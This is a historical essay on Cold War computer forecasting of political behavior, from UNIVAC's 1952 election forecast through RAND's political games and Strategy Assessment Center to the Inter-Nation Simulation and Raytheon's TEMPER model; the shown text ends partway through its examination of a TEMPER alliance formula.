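# Cold War attempts to forecast political behavior by computer and why they failed

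## The machines, the money and the idea of a predictive social science

Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, institutions in the United States and the Soviet Union built computer systems to predict or steer political behavior. American projects covered voters, rebels, foreign governments and the villages of South Vietnam. Soviet planners tried to manage a national economy by computer, and the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, used a computer model to judge whether the United States was preparing a surprise attack. Nearly all of these systems produced results, but few of the results were good guides to what people would do. Officials sometimes acted on the results anyway.

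The American projects grew out of the decade after the Second World War, when computers first came on the market and social scientists first had large sums to spend. Simple arithmetic partly explains the limits on the models of society that those computers could run.

### What the computers could do

The U.S. Census Bureau's *UNIVAC I* identifies the machine the bureau contracted for in 1951 as the first successful civilian computer. UNIVAC I cost about a million dollars, and the Computer History Museum's *UNIVAC* reports that customers had installed 46 of them within six years. It carried out roughly 1,900 operations a second. The VIP Club's *UNIVAC I Technical* gives its memory capacity as 1,000 "words" of twelve characters, or four to five typed pages. All other data had to be kept on magnetic tape.

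Computers quickly became faster. IBM's *7090 Data Processing System* (1959) gives the new 7090's speed as about 208,000 additions a second, five times that of the model before it. Memory also grew, but the largest version held only 196,608 characters, according to IBM's *709-7090 Data Processing System* (1960).

Data usually entered the computer on punched cards. A clerk at a keyboard machine punched holes in a stiff card, which typically had 80 columns and held one character in each. Survey interviews suited this format because one column could hold the respondent's religion, another their party, and another an answer about foreign policy. An Army catalog of computers, BRL's *UNIVAC LARC* (1961), lists readers that took in 450 cards a minute, so a file of 100,000 interviews at one card each needed nearly four hours. The memory of a 7090 could hold the contents of fewer than 2,500 cards at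 once, so anyone who wanted to represent a national electorate in the machine had good reason to combine people into groups.

Researchers also usually couldn't sit down at the machine and experiment. The Computer History Museum's *IBM 7090 Data Processing System* describes the usual arrangement, batch processing, in which the user handed a job to a trained operator and waited hours or days for the printout. To learn whether a result depends on a doubtful assumption, modelers have to change the assumption and rerun the model many times, and few did much of this at one run a day. There were exceptions, such as an IBM 7094, the 7090's successor, which MIT adapted so that many users could share it at once. Bitsavers, an archive of computing documents, counts that system among the earliest of its kind.

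Machine time was also expensive. The Army catalog lists the LARC, then near the top of the range, at $6 million, or $135,000 a month to rent. University researchers mostly shared smaller machines. The IBM 650s at Columbia's Watson Laboratory supported more than 200 research projects, according to the university's own account, Columbia University Computing History.

Even so, the attraction is easy to understand. According to IBM's 1960 manual, one large calculation would take fifteen years with pencil and paper, 80 weeks with a desk calculator and five seconds on a 7090. The Census Bureau was already using UNIVAC to draw samples and to weight them, which means adjusting the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. This tedious work had kept survey research small.

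### Who paid, and for what

Surveys gave social scientists their data. George Gallup made the opinion poll famous by correctly predicting Franklin Roosevelt's victory in 1936, then damaged its reputation in 1948 by wrongly predicting a victory for Thomas Dewey. Pollsters spent the next four years working out what had gone wrong.

The money came largely from the Ford Foundation, whose Behavioral Sciences Division operated from 1951 to 1957. Science for the People's *Ford Foundation and Social Control*, which is hostile to the foundation, puts the division's grants at over $23 million and calls this the largest investment in the field by any institution, including the federal government. The division gave out much of it in small grants. Ten days after the 1952 election, The Harvard Crimson's *Faculty Members Get Ford Grants* (1952) reported 45 awards of $5,500 each to scholars at 15 universities,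 for research into "factors which influence or determine human conduct." The Harvard recipients included the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Samuel Stouffer. Stouffer had directed the Army's surveys of its soldiers during World War II.

"Behavioral science" was such a loose label that the economist Kenneth Boulding joked it covered anything "that gets money from the Ford Foundation." The money changed what scholars worked on. An older generation of political scientists had studied constitutions and ideas. The new approach, behavioralism, meant studying what voters and officials observably do, and preferably counting it. *The Ford Foundation and the rise of behavioralism in political science* (2012) draws on the foundation's archives to argue that Ford encouraged this approach when few political scientists followed it, and so sped its rise.

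Social scientists outside economics had not generally made predictions before this period, according to *History Does Not Compute*, Kramer's review of the historian Jill Lepore's book on the Simulmatics Corporation, a company that tried to simulate American voters. The Defense Department, the Ford Foundation and RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, now asked for predictions. Military sponsors had practical reasons for asking, and in the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for a program of research on counterinsurgency, the military and civil measures used against an armed rebel movement.

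### UNIVAC on election night, 1952

Most Americans first saw a computer on November 4, 1952, when CBS used a UNIVAC to forecast the presidential election between the Republican Dwight Eisenhower and the Democrat Adlai Stevenson. In *Battle of the Brains*, Chinoy (2010) reconstructs the night from recordings of the broadcast and participants' papers. The computer was in a Philadelphia factory, and the control panel that viewers saw in the New York studio was not connected to it. Technicians had wired the panel's bulbs to Christmas-tree flashers.

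Remington Rand, the manufacturer, had assumed the forecasting would be easy. It found that no formula existed, and on October 7 hired Max Woodbury, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, "for a few days." Three weeks later he had eight people working 60-hour weeks on hand-operated calculators. He finished the equations eight days before the vote.

For states that had begun to report, the program blended the vote expected from past elections with the returns so far, giving the returns more weight as the night went on. CBS had supplied hourly returns from 1944 and 1948 for comparison. For states with no returns yet, Sidney Alexander, an economic adviser to CBS, suggested applying the swing, or the difference between the expected and actual vote, from the states already counting. To use invented figures, if past voting suggested 46 percent for Eisenhower in those states and he was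 getting 54, the program would raise his expected share elsewhere by a similar amount. A state where he was expected to get 45 percent would then be forecast at about 53. In eight states where the big cities voted differently from the countryside, the program handled the two separately.

With 3,398,745 of some 61 million votes counted, the computer in Philadelphia predicted a landslide for Eisenhower, with 43 states and 438 electoral votes to Stevenson's five states and 93 electoral votes. It put the popular vote at about 33 million to 19 million. Some copies of the printout gave the odds of an Eisenhower victory as "00 to 1" because the programmers had not left room for a three-digit number.

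The people in the room did not believe the forecast. The polls had pointed to a close race, and the forecast gave Eisenhower southern states from which hardly any votes had come in. The team was exhausted. Woodbury and his colleague Herbert Mitchell later said there had also been no time to try the whole procedure on earlier elections. So the team held the forecast back, looked for a programming error, found none, and then weakened the part of the program that applied the swing to uncounted states.

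Participants disagree about what happened next, but the broadcast survives. At about 10:30 CBS aired a forecast of 314 electoral votes to 217 for Eisenhower. An hour later the forecast had him ahead by only 270 to 261, at odds of eight to seven, with Stevenson winning the popular vote. Shortly before midnight the odds swung back to 100 to 1 for Eisenhower. Arthur Draper of Remington Rand then admitted on air that there had been an earlier forecast, saying, "It was right, we were wrong."

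*Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?* (Bochannek, 2012) records a final electoral count of 442 to 89, so the suppressed forecast had missed by four votes. That near miss made the forecast famous, but its implied popular vote was less accurate. Eisenhower won by 33.8 million to 27.3 million, or 55 percent of the votes for the two men, where the forecast implied about 63 percent. The program had overstated his lead by more than seven million votes. It came so close in the electoral college because winner-take-all states turn a comfortable national lead into a much larger electoral one. Woodbury's team was wrong to expect a close race, but its suspicion that something in the swing calculation was too strong was reasonable.

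The legend is also wrong that only the computer could have shown how the election was going. The first forecast is usually timed at 8:30, but Chinoy points out that the count on CBS did not pass three million until just before 9:15. *The Year Election Night First Became a TV Event* (Friedman, 2024) reports Chinoy's later estimate that the forecast came between about nine and ten o'clock. By then, reporters were reaching the same conclusion by comparing early returns with those of 1948. The *Hartford Courant* had given Connecticut to Eisenhower at 7:40. The Massachusetts figures in the computer were wrong all night, even though three operators typed the input separately so that the copies could be compared.

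The program projected a count of votes that people had already cast or would cast within a few hours. It did not model how voters decide. Its equations had no variables for the Korean War, prices or Eisenhower's fame, and nobody could have used them in September to advise either candidate. The broadcast still impressed people with larger ambitions, including the advertising executive Ed Greenfield, who later founded Simulmatics.

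### Three tasks, and how to check each of them

Simulating a citizen is very different from projecting a vote count, but sponsors in this period often overlooked the difference. They tended to want three different things from a single system.

Measurement establishes current facts, such as how many people favor a candidate or which districts a government controls. In principle, a better measurement can correct a bad one. Forecasting predicts what will happen, and a forecast can be checked by waiting. The third task is to work out what would happen if someone took a particular action, such as a candidate giving a certain speech or an army moving into a certain valley. Waiting is not enough to check this, because only one course of events takes place and the other has to be inferred from an experiment or a sound theory of causes.

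Success at predicting votes does not carry over to working out how to change them. A swing to Eisenhower in Connecticut was good evidence of how New York had voted, but Stevenson could not have learned from it what he might have said to win either state.

A simulation is a model that people or a computer run step by step to see what its assumptions imply. It can serve any of the three purposes, and the same printout can look like a description, a prediction or advice. Which of these the simulation should count as depends on the tests it has passed. Describing those tests requires a few terms.

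*Validation* means checking a model's output against facts that were not used to build it. *Retrodiction* means reproducing an outcome that the builders already knew when they built or adjusted the model. The UNIVAC team had what it needed to validate its model except time. It could have fitted its equations to the elections up to 1944, fed in the hourly returns from 1948 as if they were arriving live, and checked whether the program predicted Harry Truman's victory. Fitting the equations to 1948 as well and then "predicting" that election would have been only retrodiction. A model with enough adjustable parts can nearly always pass that test, because its builders can keep adjusting it until it does.

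A forecast also needs a *baseline*, a simple rule it must beat to be worth having. The most common one predicts the same result as last time. On election night the natural baseline was a reporter with the 1948 returns on his desk, and the computer had little or no advantage over him.

Baselines matter most when the event is rare, as coups, revolutions and wars are. Take a warning system that is 95 percent accurate, in the sense that it sounds an alarm in 95 percent of the cases where a crisis is coming and stays quiet in 95 percent of the cases where none is. Let crises occur in 2 percent of country-years, a country-year being one country observed for one year. In 1,000 country-years there will be 20 crises, and the system works out like this:

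| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| No alarm | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system catches 19 of the 20 crises, but 49 of its 68 alarms, or 72 percent, are false. Quiet years outnumber crisis years so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones. Accuracy would have to reach 98 percent for half the alarms to be genuine. A rule that always predicts "no crisis," using no information about any country, is right in 980 cases out of 1,000, against 950 for the warning system.

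That rule is useless as a warning, so the percentage of correct answers is a poor way to score such a system. A better evaluation measures how many crises the system catches, how many false alarms it raises, and whether a cheaper method would do as well. A system that watches 100 countries needs a decade to cover 1,000 country-years, which would include only 20 crises. A sponsor who wants results by the next budget will be tempted to settle for retrodiction, which tests the system on past events.

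The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how people respond to an alarm. The system in the example would give about seven alarms a year, two real and five false. It would be well worth the effort if an analyst only had to read the embassy cables more closely after each one. But if every alarm put nuclear forces on alert, the five false ones could be far more dangerous than having no system at all.

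## RAND: from political games to programmed leaders

There had never been a war between nuclear powers, so RAND's analysts could not test their methods on past cases the way election forecasters can. From the mid-1950s to the 1980s they relied on expert judgment instead. At first, experts played the governments themselves. Later RAND polled them by questionnaire, and finally programmers wrote their opinions into software that could play the governments without them.

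### Two Cold War games

RAND's mathematicians made the first attempt in 1954, when a group that included Alexander Mood and Olaf Helmer designed a political game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs it from RAND's archives. The players jointly ran nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, pay for sabotage and go to war, and fixed tables determined the results. For example, a hydrogen-bomb attack destroyed between 30 and 60 percent of the target's capital and between 15 and 40 percent of its population, depending on the circumstances.

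Helmer wanted the designers to use judgment when they wrote the rules, but he wanted none used during play. He described the player as "something like an analogue computer" that took in stimuli and produced decisions, and he hoped the outcomes would predict the consequences of American strategies. In one early session, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player who controlled a made-up Middle East then occupied both countries. The final round ended in atomic war after about two years of game time.

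RAND's Social Science Division thought the political side of this game absurd. Two of its members, Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, designed a rival game with their colleagues Joseph Goldsen and Victor Hunt, and the division played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) describes the technique, in which people play governments and umpires judge the results of their moves.

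A team that wanted to act wrote down its move, with a date and a note of who should know about it, and handed the paper to the umpires. The umpires decided whether the real government could make that move, given its laws, past conduct and weapons. The team could dispute their decision. If the move stood, the umpires told the other teams what they thought would leak out, which was sometimes incomplete or false. Players called "Nature" added events that no government controls, such as a famine or the death of a leader. When a line of play ended, the umpires could go back to an earlier move and try something else.

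The fourth round lasted all of April 1956, and thirteen people from RAND and the State Department worked on it almost full time. The diplomat Edward Page and two RAND specialists, Raymond Garthoff and Robert Tucker, played the Soviet government. Other teams played the United States and Western Europe. The Soviet and European teams had to do what they believed their governments would do, but the American team could try any strategy it thought best, including ones that domestic politics would have ruled out.

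In one play the Soviet team kept modernizing its forces but avoided aggressive moves and pursued a "peaceful" foreign policy. This caused more trouble for NATO than a threat might have. The European players did not want to spend heavily on weapons until someone convinced them that the weapons would make sense in a future war, and they became more aware of how many people an atomic war in Europe would kill. The French team's changing governments and shifting commitments exasperated the Americans. The argument produced an analysis of the terms on which the United States might share nuclear weapons with its allies, which Goldsen counted among the game's most useful results.

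### Why the social scientists wanted people

The social scientists believed that culture, psychology and emotion drove international politics, and that nobody could put these into a formula. Bloomfield, an MIT professor who took up the method, reports in his talk *Political Gaming* (1959) that RAND's experimenters gave up assigning numerical values to political and economic factors quite early, because they had concluded that a formal scoring system would oversimplify the world and confuse their assessment of strategies. Harold Guetzkow at Northwestern University was taking the opposite approach with his Inter-Nation Simulation, which gave invented countries numerical resources.

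Human players also have a practical advantage. A programmer has to decide in advance whether, for example, a population will cooperate with an occupying army, and that assumption is likely to stay hidden in the code. Quade and Boucher (1968) point out in *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, a RAND textbook, that the players and umpires in a game can settle such questions as they come up, where everyone can see them do it.

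Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the social scientists' game. Emery attributes this to its realism, which made players feel how serious their decisions were. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, noticed that people who had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in print became as cautious as the officials they had criticized. After a later game at MIT, a graduate student and staunch Democrat said he now sympathized with John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state.

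Emery's explanation is plausible, and some later evidence fits it. He cites Reid Pauly's study of 26 political-military games from 1958 to 1972, in which players used nuclear weapons only twice. But the two RAND games differed in much more than realism. The social scientists told most of their players to behave as real governments would, and their umpires could reject implausible moves, so an opening exchange of hydrogen bombs was never likely. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) compared three crisis games at RAND and found that a game's structure sometimes dictated how fast the violence escalated. Restraint in a game therefore depends partly on its design and is weak evidence of what a president would do.

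Goldhamer was modest about prediction at first. In 1954 he wrote that he was not proposing a quick and effective way to test Cold War strategies. He wanted the players to argue, and expected to learn most from their arguments. In 1959 he and Speier listed testing strategies among the benefits, along with education and finding new research questions. The claim about testing was the weakest, because the Soviet team in the April 1956 game was three Americans, and a strategy that failed against them had failed only against their idea of the Soviet Union.

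Bloomfield made this objection himself. He called predicting the future by gaming "the ultimate temerity," partly because "culture-bound Americans" might not react as foreign leaders would. Quade and Boucher added that the typical military game portrays governments as too rational, with consistent aims and a clear reading of the intelligence. They thought the predictions could only be as good as the intuition of the experts taking part.

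Political games were also slow. The fourth round took more than a person-year of work and produced little more than one course of events. Nobody could rerun it with only one assumption changed, because the players would remember the first game. These drawbacks mattered less for training, and the method spread. Mandel's *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises* lists MIT, the Pentagon and the CIA among the places where American policymakers played such games.

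### Delphi: polling the experts

RAND's other answer to the lack of a theory was to ask experts for their forecasts directly. People on committees are known to follow the majority and to be reluctant to drop an opinion once they have defended it in public. The Delphi method, which Helmer helped to develop, therefore keeps the experts apart and anonymous.

Quade and Boucher describe a version with four rounds. Suppose that in the first round eleven experts estimate how many years a certain government will last, and their answers (invented here) are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 30. The median is 6, and the middle half of the answers runs from 3 to 12. In the second round the organizers send these figures to everyone and invite them to reconsider. Anyone whose answer still falls outside the middle range has to give a reason. In the third round the organizers circulate the reasons without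 names, together with the new median and range, and ask those who remain outside the range why the arguments did not persuade them. In the fourth round the experts read these replies and make their final estimates, and the median of those becomes the group's answer.

The answers usually converge, but Quade and Boucher were unsure why. The experts might be learning from each other's arguments. Or, since only outliers have to justify their answers, experts without strong convictions might move toward the median to save trouble. The method could then strengthen the bandwagon effect it was meant to reduce.

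Agreement among experts also doesn't show that they are right. The first Delphi experiment, in about 1948, combined the tips of several horse-racing handicappers, which could soon be checked against race results. RAND's textbook applies the method to the problem of speeding a nation's recovery after a thermonuclear war, where experts could agree on an answer without anyone finding out whether it was right. By 1968 RAND had not tried Delphi in a major study of its own. Other organizations had, but Quade and Boucher thought the value of most of these exercises was hard to judge, except for short-range business forecasts.

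### Replacing the players with programs

By 1971 researchers at RAND were looking for a compromise between free and formal games. In *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, Shubik and Brewer (1971) set out the complaints that nobody could replicate a free game and that a formal game left no room to explore anything its designers had not included. They proposed a game for one person and a computer, an idea RAND took much further in the 1980s.

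Andrew Marshall, an umpire in the April 1956 game, was a link between the earlier project and the later one. By the late 1970s he was the Pentagon's director of net assessment, responsible for comparing American military strength with that of rivals. Many nuclear analysts then thought their field relied too heavily on counting weapons and calculating a single exchange of missiles, and took little account of how Soviet leaders thought about war. In 1979 the Pentagon asked for proposals for a new approach, and RAND began work on its Strategy Assessment Center in April 1980.

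*The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes a plan to keep the structure of a political game, in which each side responds to the other, but replace some or all of the players with computer programs. Red Agent stood for the Soviet leadership and Blue Agent for the American one. A simpler program, Scenario Agent, covered all other countries and determined, for example, whether an ally would let American aircraft use its bases. Force Agent tracked armies, ships and missiles around the world and calculated the results of battles. A game ran for perhaps ten to thirty superpower moves, with the other countries responding in between.

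The agents followed if-then rules. Programmers say that a rule "fires" when the facts satisfy its "if" part and the computer carries out its "then" part. In an ordinary program of the time, such a rule might be hard to find in the code. RAND used methods from artificial intelligence research that kept the rules readable, so an analyst who saw Red Agent do something odd could trace the rule responsible and change it.

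The version running in 1982 began each move by comparing the current situation, including where fighting was going on and which countries had mobilized, with a file of situations that analysts had worked through beforehand. It then followed the instructions stored with the closest match. These could call for a look-ahead, in which the program played a short game inside the main game to estimate where each option would lead.

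### One decision by two Ivans

RAND's experts did not agree on how Soviet leaders would behave, so the center wrote more than one set of rules. It called the Soviet versions Ivan 1 and Ivan 2 and the American ones Sam 1 and Sam 2. Nine traits defined each Ivan, a simulated Soviet leader, and each trait had two or three settings. For example, his willingness to take risks could be low, moderate or high, and his view of American intentions could be optimistic, neutral or alarmist. Other traits covered patience, acceptance of heavy losses and how carefully he looked ahead.

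Two of Davis and Winnefeld's examples, combined, show how a decision could go. Red is preparing to invade a neighboring country, X, and has a fast plan and a slow one. The United States puts its forces on alert around the world. Red Agent matches this situation to its file and tries both plans in a look-ahead, using its own model of the United States to predict the American response and Force Agent's calculations to forecast the fighting.

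The rules then have to give the American alert a meaning. RAND made Ivan 1 adventurous, ready to take risks and contemptuous of the United States, and Ivan 2 more easily alarmed. The same alert therefore leads to different decisions:

| American action | Ivan 1 | Ivan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide alert only | Treats it as a sign of timidity and goes ahead | Takes alarm and adjusts the plan |
| Forces also sent to the region | Takes alarm | Takes alarm |

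An analyst who ran this game would find that an alert alone restrains a nervous Soviet leadership but not a reckless one, because the people who wrote the rules had built in that result. Only the combined effect of many rules over many moves could surprise them.

Some of those surprises came from mistakes that the designers had deliberately made possible. Red Agent's model of the United States could be wrong. If it predicted that Washington would back down, Red might choose the fast invasion and then face a Blue Agent programmed to fight. Davis and Winnefeld wanted the system to allow such errors because they thought a general nuclear war was more likely to start from a miscalculation in a smaller conflict than from one side's confidence that it could win.

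Automation also made it practical to vary the assumptions. Two Ivans, two Sams, two patterns of behavior by allies and three assumptions about how well each army fights make 24 different games. At the pace of April 1956, human teams would need two years to play them all, and they would get bored and start repeating themselves or trying new ideas. A program given the same inputs produces the same game every time, so if the analyst changes one assumption and the outcome changes, that assumption is the reason.

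The interim system still needed people to type in information, correct errors and do some of the calculations. RAND used it in 1982 for illustrative experiments on a war that began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, spread to Europe and ended with the two superpowers launching nuclear strikes on each other's homelands.

### What the rules rested on

The rules about Soviet leaders came from the judgment of specialists, who drew on Soviet military writings and their knowledge of Soviet history. This was a reasonable start, but the Soviet team had used much the same kind of evidence in 1956. A computer could apply an expert's opinion more consistently than the expert would, but this did not make the opinion any better founded.

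The nine traits can be combined in 13,122 ways, but RAND was working with only two Ivans. Nobody had the evidence to say which of the other combinations most closely matched the actual Soviet leaders. One setting allowed for an alarmist view of American intentions, for example, but outsiders could hardly judge how alarmed Soviet leaders were in the early 1980s, when the KGB was running its own computer model of an American surprise attack.

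Past crises offered only limited help. Analysts could have written an Ivan that withdrew its missiles from Cuba, as the Soviet Union did in 1962, but this would have been retrodiction, because they already knew how that crisis had ended. *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery 1994), first presented in 1988, lists a further difficulty, "equifinality," which means that quite different processes can lead to the same result. A cautious Ivan would withdraw the missiles, and so would a reckless one that believed an American attack was hours away. Both would fit the known case equally well but might behave very differently in the next crisis.

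Davis and Winnefeld acknowledged that the programs "can be no better than the programmed rules" and said that they shared many of the skeptics' concerns. They defended the system as a way to explore assumptions. An ordinary planning study starts with a scenario, such as a Soviet attack in a certain place after a certain amount of warning, and the analysts work out the battle. RAND's system produced the scenario at the end, so a planner who wanted to study a particular war had to find assumptions about both governments that would lead to it. RAND's staff called the system an "assumptions trap." They also found that preparing the experiments improved their own thinking, whatever the programs then did.

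This is a good defense of the system as an aid to argument. If a war plan works only when Ivan is programmed to be timid, a planner should want to know that, even without knowing what the real Soviet leaders are like. In *People of the Machine*, a history of computers in Cold War foreign policy, Rohde argues that the builders of such systems generally hoped to help analysts decide rather than replace them. RAND's programs did replace players, but people still wrote the rules and could overrule the programs at any move.

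The defense does not cover all the uses Davis and Winnefeld hoped for. They expected a mature system to test war plans, show whether American forces were adequate and describe the military balance in a new way. These uses depend on how the Soviet Union would actually respond, so they require rules that are at least roughly true. Running many scenarios could also make the uncertainty look smaller than it was. Suppose that in the 24 games above, war breaks out in all twelve of Ivan 1's games and none of Ivan 2's, or 50 percent of the total. If the analyst adds a third Ivan, as reckless as the first, the figure rises to 24 games out of 36, or 67 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about Moscow. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* includes a display of outcome frequencies across a range of scenarios, and a busy official could easily have read such figures as probabilities.

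### What the Pentagon did with it

By March 1983 the Pentagon had paid for research and a working experimental system but had not yet made the system part of its planning. RAND thought an interim version could handle serious problems, though inefficiently. Davis and Winnefeld proposed a permanent center to serve the offices of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They expected that the government could decide on the center in about two years, once military officers and civilian officials had tried a full prototype.

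Five years later Mallery, who worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reviewed the published systems for modeling foreign policy decisions and found none ready for practical use. He thought such models could make theories of international relations more exact, and he wanted a new academic field devoted to them. But he noted that some systems were already appearing in military and intelligence organizations, and he judged it "ill-advised" to apply artificial intelligence to critical areas of national defense. For immediate results he recommended networked workstations with electronic mail and well-indexed files, so that officials could spend less time looking for papers and more time thinking.

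## Simulating world politics: the Inter-Nation Simulation and TEMPER

RAND's social scientists had given up on scoring international politics with numbers, but Harold Guetzkow at Northwestern thought part of it could still be calculated. In his Inter-Nation Simulation, people played the leaders of invented countries, and fixed formulas determined how their decisions affected the economy, the armed forces and their own chances of staying in power. In the early 1960s Raytheon, a defense contractor, built TEMPER, a model for the Pentagon in which formulas determined the leaders' decisions too.

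### Leaders who could lose their jobs

Guetzkow studied organizations before he turned to world politics. In the early 1950s he worked with Herbert Simon, James March and Richard Cyert at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and a biographical essay, *Harold Guetzkow*, traces the idea of simulation to his time there. He moved to Northwestern in 1957. Krend (1970) quotes his definition of a simulation, which allows both "symbolic" and "replicate" parts. In the Inter-Nation Simulation, the symbolic parts were the formulas and the replicate parts were the players who stood in for real leaders.

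A few variables described each country. Basic capability was a single number for its people, resources and industry, and force capability measured its conventional and nuclear weapons. Other variables recorded how satisfied the leaders' supporters were with their standard of living and with the nation's security. Decision latitude measured how far the political system let leaders ignore discontent, and was high for a dictator. Satisfaction and decision latitude together determined the leaders' probability of staying in office.

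A cycle of play took about an hour. The players began with a form showing their country's current condition, and divided its basic capability among consumer goods, weapons and investment. Meanwhile they wrote to other governments, traded, gave aid, signed treaties or threatened war. At the end of the cycle they handed in the form, and the staff applied the formulas and returned the new figures. From time to time a random draw, weighted by the leaders' probability of keeping office, decided whether they stayed in power.

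Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government moves a tenth of its resources from consumer goods to missiles. Its supporters are now safer but poorer. If its leaders are elected and have little latitude, their chance of keeping office might fall from 80 to 60 percent. The staff then draw a number between 1 and 100, and the leaders stay if it is 60 or lower. For a dictator who made the same choice, the chance might fall only from 95 to 93 percent.

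RAND's umpires could judge such a choice on its merits and hear objections from the players. Guetzkow's simulation used formulas that players could not challenge, and these contained his own assumptions about how much people resent paying for weapons. But the same decision always had the same effect, so a researcher could run the simulation many times and compare the results. Using students as players made the repeated runs affordable.

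### Nuclear weapons and July 1914

Richard Brody, one of Guetzkow's collaborators, used the simulation to study how the spread of nuclear weapons would affect alliances. In an experiment he published in 1963, high-school students played seven countries, three students to each, in seventeen runs. At first only the leading country in each of two rival blocs had nuclear weapons. When the other countries got them partway through, the blocs loosened. Players saw less threat from the opposing bloc and more from within their own, and the smaller countries depended less on their leader.

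Brody's seventeen runs gave much better evidence than a single political game could, but only about teenagers working within Guetzkow's rules. The history of the period only partly fits his result. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, much as the experiment would suggest. But Britain had the bomb from 1952 and stayed close to Washington. China had already fallen out with Moscow before its first test in 1964, so the bomb could not have caused that split.

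Researchers also tested the simulation by starting it from a real crisis. *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) describes two trial runs at Northwestern in the summer of 1961, paid for by a Navy research project on deterrence. Students played Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia but weren't told that these were the countries they represented. The researchers gave them a disguised history, policy statements, sketches of the leaders' personalities and real diplomatic messages with the names changed.

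Among the French leaders, they included Philippe Berthelot, a foreign ministry official who could not bind his government, because he was running the ministry while the president and premier were away in Russia. They based the sketches on personality traits they found in documents by and about each man, using categories from standard psychological tests. They had not checked whether a second reader would find the same traits, and they called the results tentative.

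To compare the students with the statesmen, the Hermanns searched the students' messages for the kinds of statement that a Stanford group had already analyzed in the documents of 1914. The Stanford group had argued that leaders who saw enough hostility around them would go to war even if they thought their own side was weaker. The Hermanns' coders agreed well, with reliability scores of 0.82 for hostility and 0.83 for capability, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the choice of countries could still affect the result. When Dina Zinnes, a political scientist, ran a similar test on the 1914 data with Serbia added to the five powers, the result was not significant. The simulation had left Serbia out, although Austria-Hungary's quarrel with it began the war.

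The disguise was also imperfect. When a questionnaire afterwards listed several historical crises, players noticed the likeness to 1914, although most also ticked other crises. A messenger had apparently mentioned the parallel to several players near the end of one run. A player who recognizes July 1914 knows that it ended in war, and may try to prevent one or feel obliged to start one.

Two runs would have been too few for a good test even if the disguise had been perfect. If the real crisis had an even chance of ending in war, a flawless simulation would produce peace in both runs a quarter of the time and war in both runs a quarter of the time. A bad simulation could easily produce the same results. The Hermanns presented the study as a trial of a method for evaluating simulations, not as a validation of this one, and reported that by 1967 nobody had run a fuller historical series.

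Some researchers wanted to run the Inter-Nation Simulation without student players. *National and International Systems* (Bremer 1970) describes a version that ran entirely on a computer, with decision rules in place of the players. By then the Pentagon had owned a fully computerized model of world politics for five years.

### TEMPER's world

TEMPER stood for Technological, Economic, Military and Political Evaluation Routine (*TEMPER Volume V. Operations Manual*, 1965). Clark Abt conceived the model at Raytheon, which paid for the early work, and the Pentagon then supported it on behalf of the Joint War Games Agency. The documentation filled seven volumes, including one of raw data. Raytheon's *TEMPER Volume II The Theory of the Model* (1965) presents it as a tool for studying global cold war conflict up to the point of general nuclear war. For example, a user could change a government's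 willingness to use force and see what happened over as many as ten years.

The computer could not handle every country separately, so the user combined 117 nations into at most 39 "nation-groups." TEMPER divided the world into thirteen land regions and seven seas, and each land region had room for one Western, one Eastern and one neutral nation-group. The program started from data describing the world on January 1, 1961, and moved forward a week at a time, with 48 weeks to the year.

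For each simulated week, TEMPER calculated how threatened every nation-group was and gave it a delayed and distorted picture of its rivals. The program then simulated any battles and moved troops and ships. It compared the world as each nation-group perceived it with the world that nation-group wanted, and treated any gap, such as too little land or too few forces, as a problem. East and West could bargain to reduce problems they shared. If a problem grew fast enough, the program registered a crisis and determined whether the nation-group would escalate, back down or stay as it was. Every twelfth week it also updated production, trade and military forces. Each week's results became the starting point for the next.

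Some nation-groups were very odd. Raytheon's sample arrangement, designed for studying a conflict in Southeast Asia, combined Austria, Switzerland, Yugoslavia, Spain, Algeria, Morocco, Tunisia and Libya into a single neutral group. The model treated this group as one united population with one foreign policy, although Algeria and Morocco had fought over their border in 1963. Denmark and Norway, both founding members of NATO, were in another neutral group with Sweden, Finland and Ireland. Users could change the groupings, but each region had room for only three groups, so separating two countries in one part of the world usually meant combining others.

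A more serious omission was that TEMPER had no direct way to represent subversion or divisions within a population. In August 1965, the date Raytheon put on the theory volume, American troops were fighting a rebel movement in South Vietnam. The model could represent that war as North Vietnam attacking its neighbor, but not as a struggle for the loyalty of South Vietnamese villagers, which many American officials considered the central issue.

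### An alliance in numbers

The political side of the model depended on equations such as the one for "political influence threat from allies." It was supposed to measure how worried a government should be when its allies lose interest in it. TEMPER gave every ally a number between 0 and 1 for how much it valued the alliance. Every twelve weeks the program applied this formula to each ally whose number had fallen because help had been offered or refused:

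threat = (value now) × (amount by which the value fell)

In Raytheon's example, an ally's value falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so the threat is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The program added up the figures for all allies, up to a limit of one third. It then combined this total with the danger to allies from their own enemies (up to one half) and the drift of neutrals (up to one sixth). A higher combined total made the nation-group more willing to tax, arm and use force.

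The formula behaves strangely when an ally leaves altogether. Take an ally that begins the quarter fully committed:

| Value at start | Value at end | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

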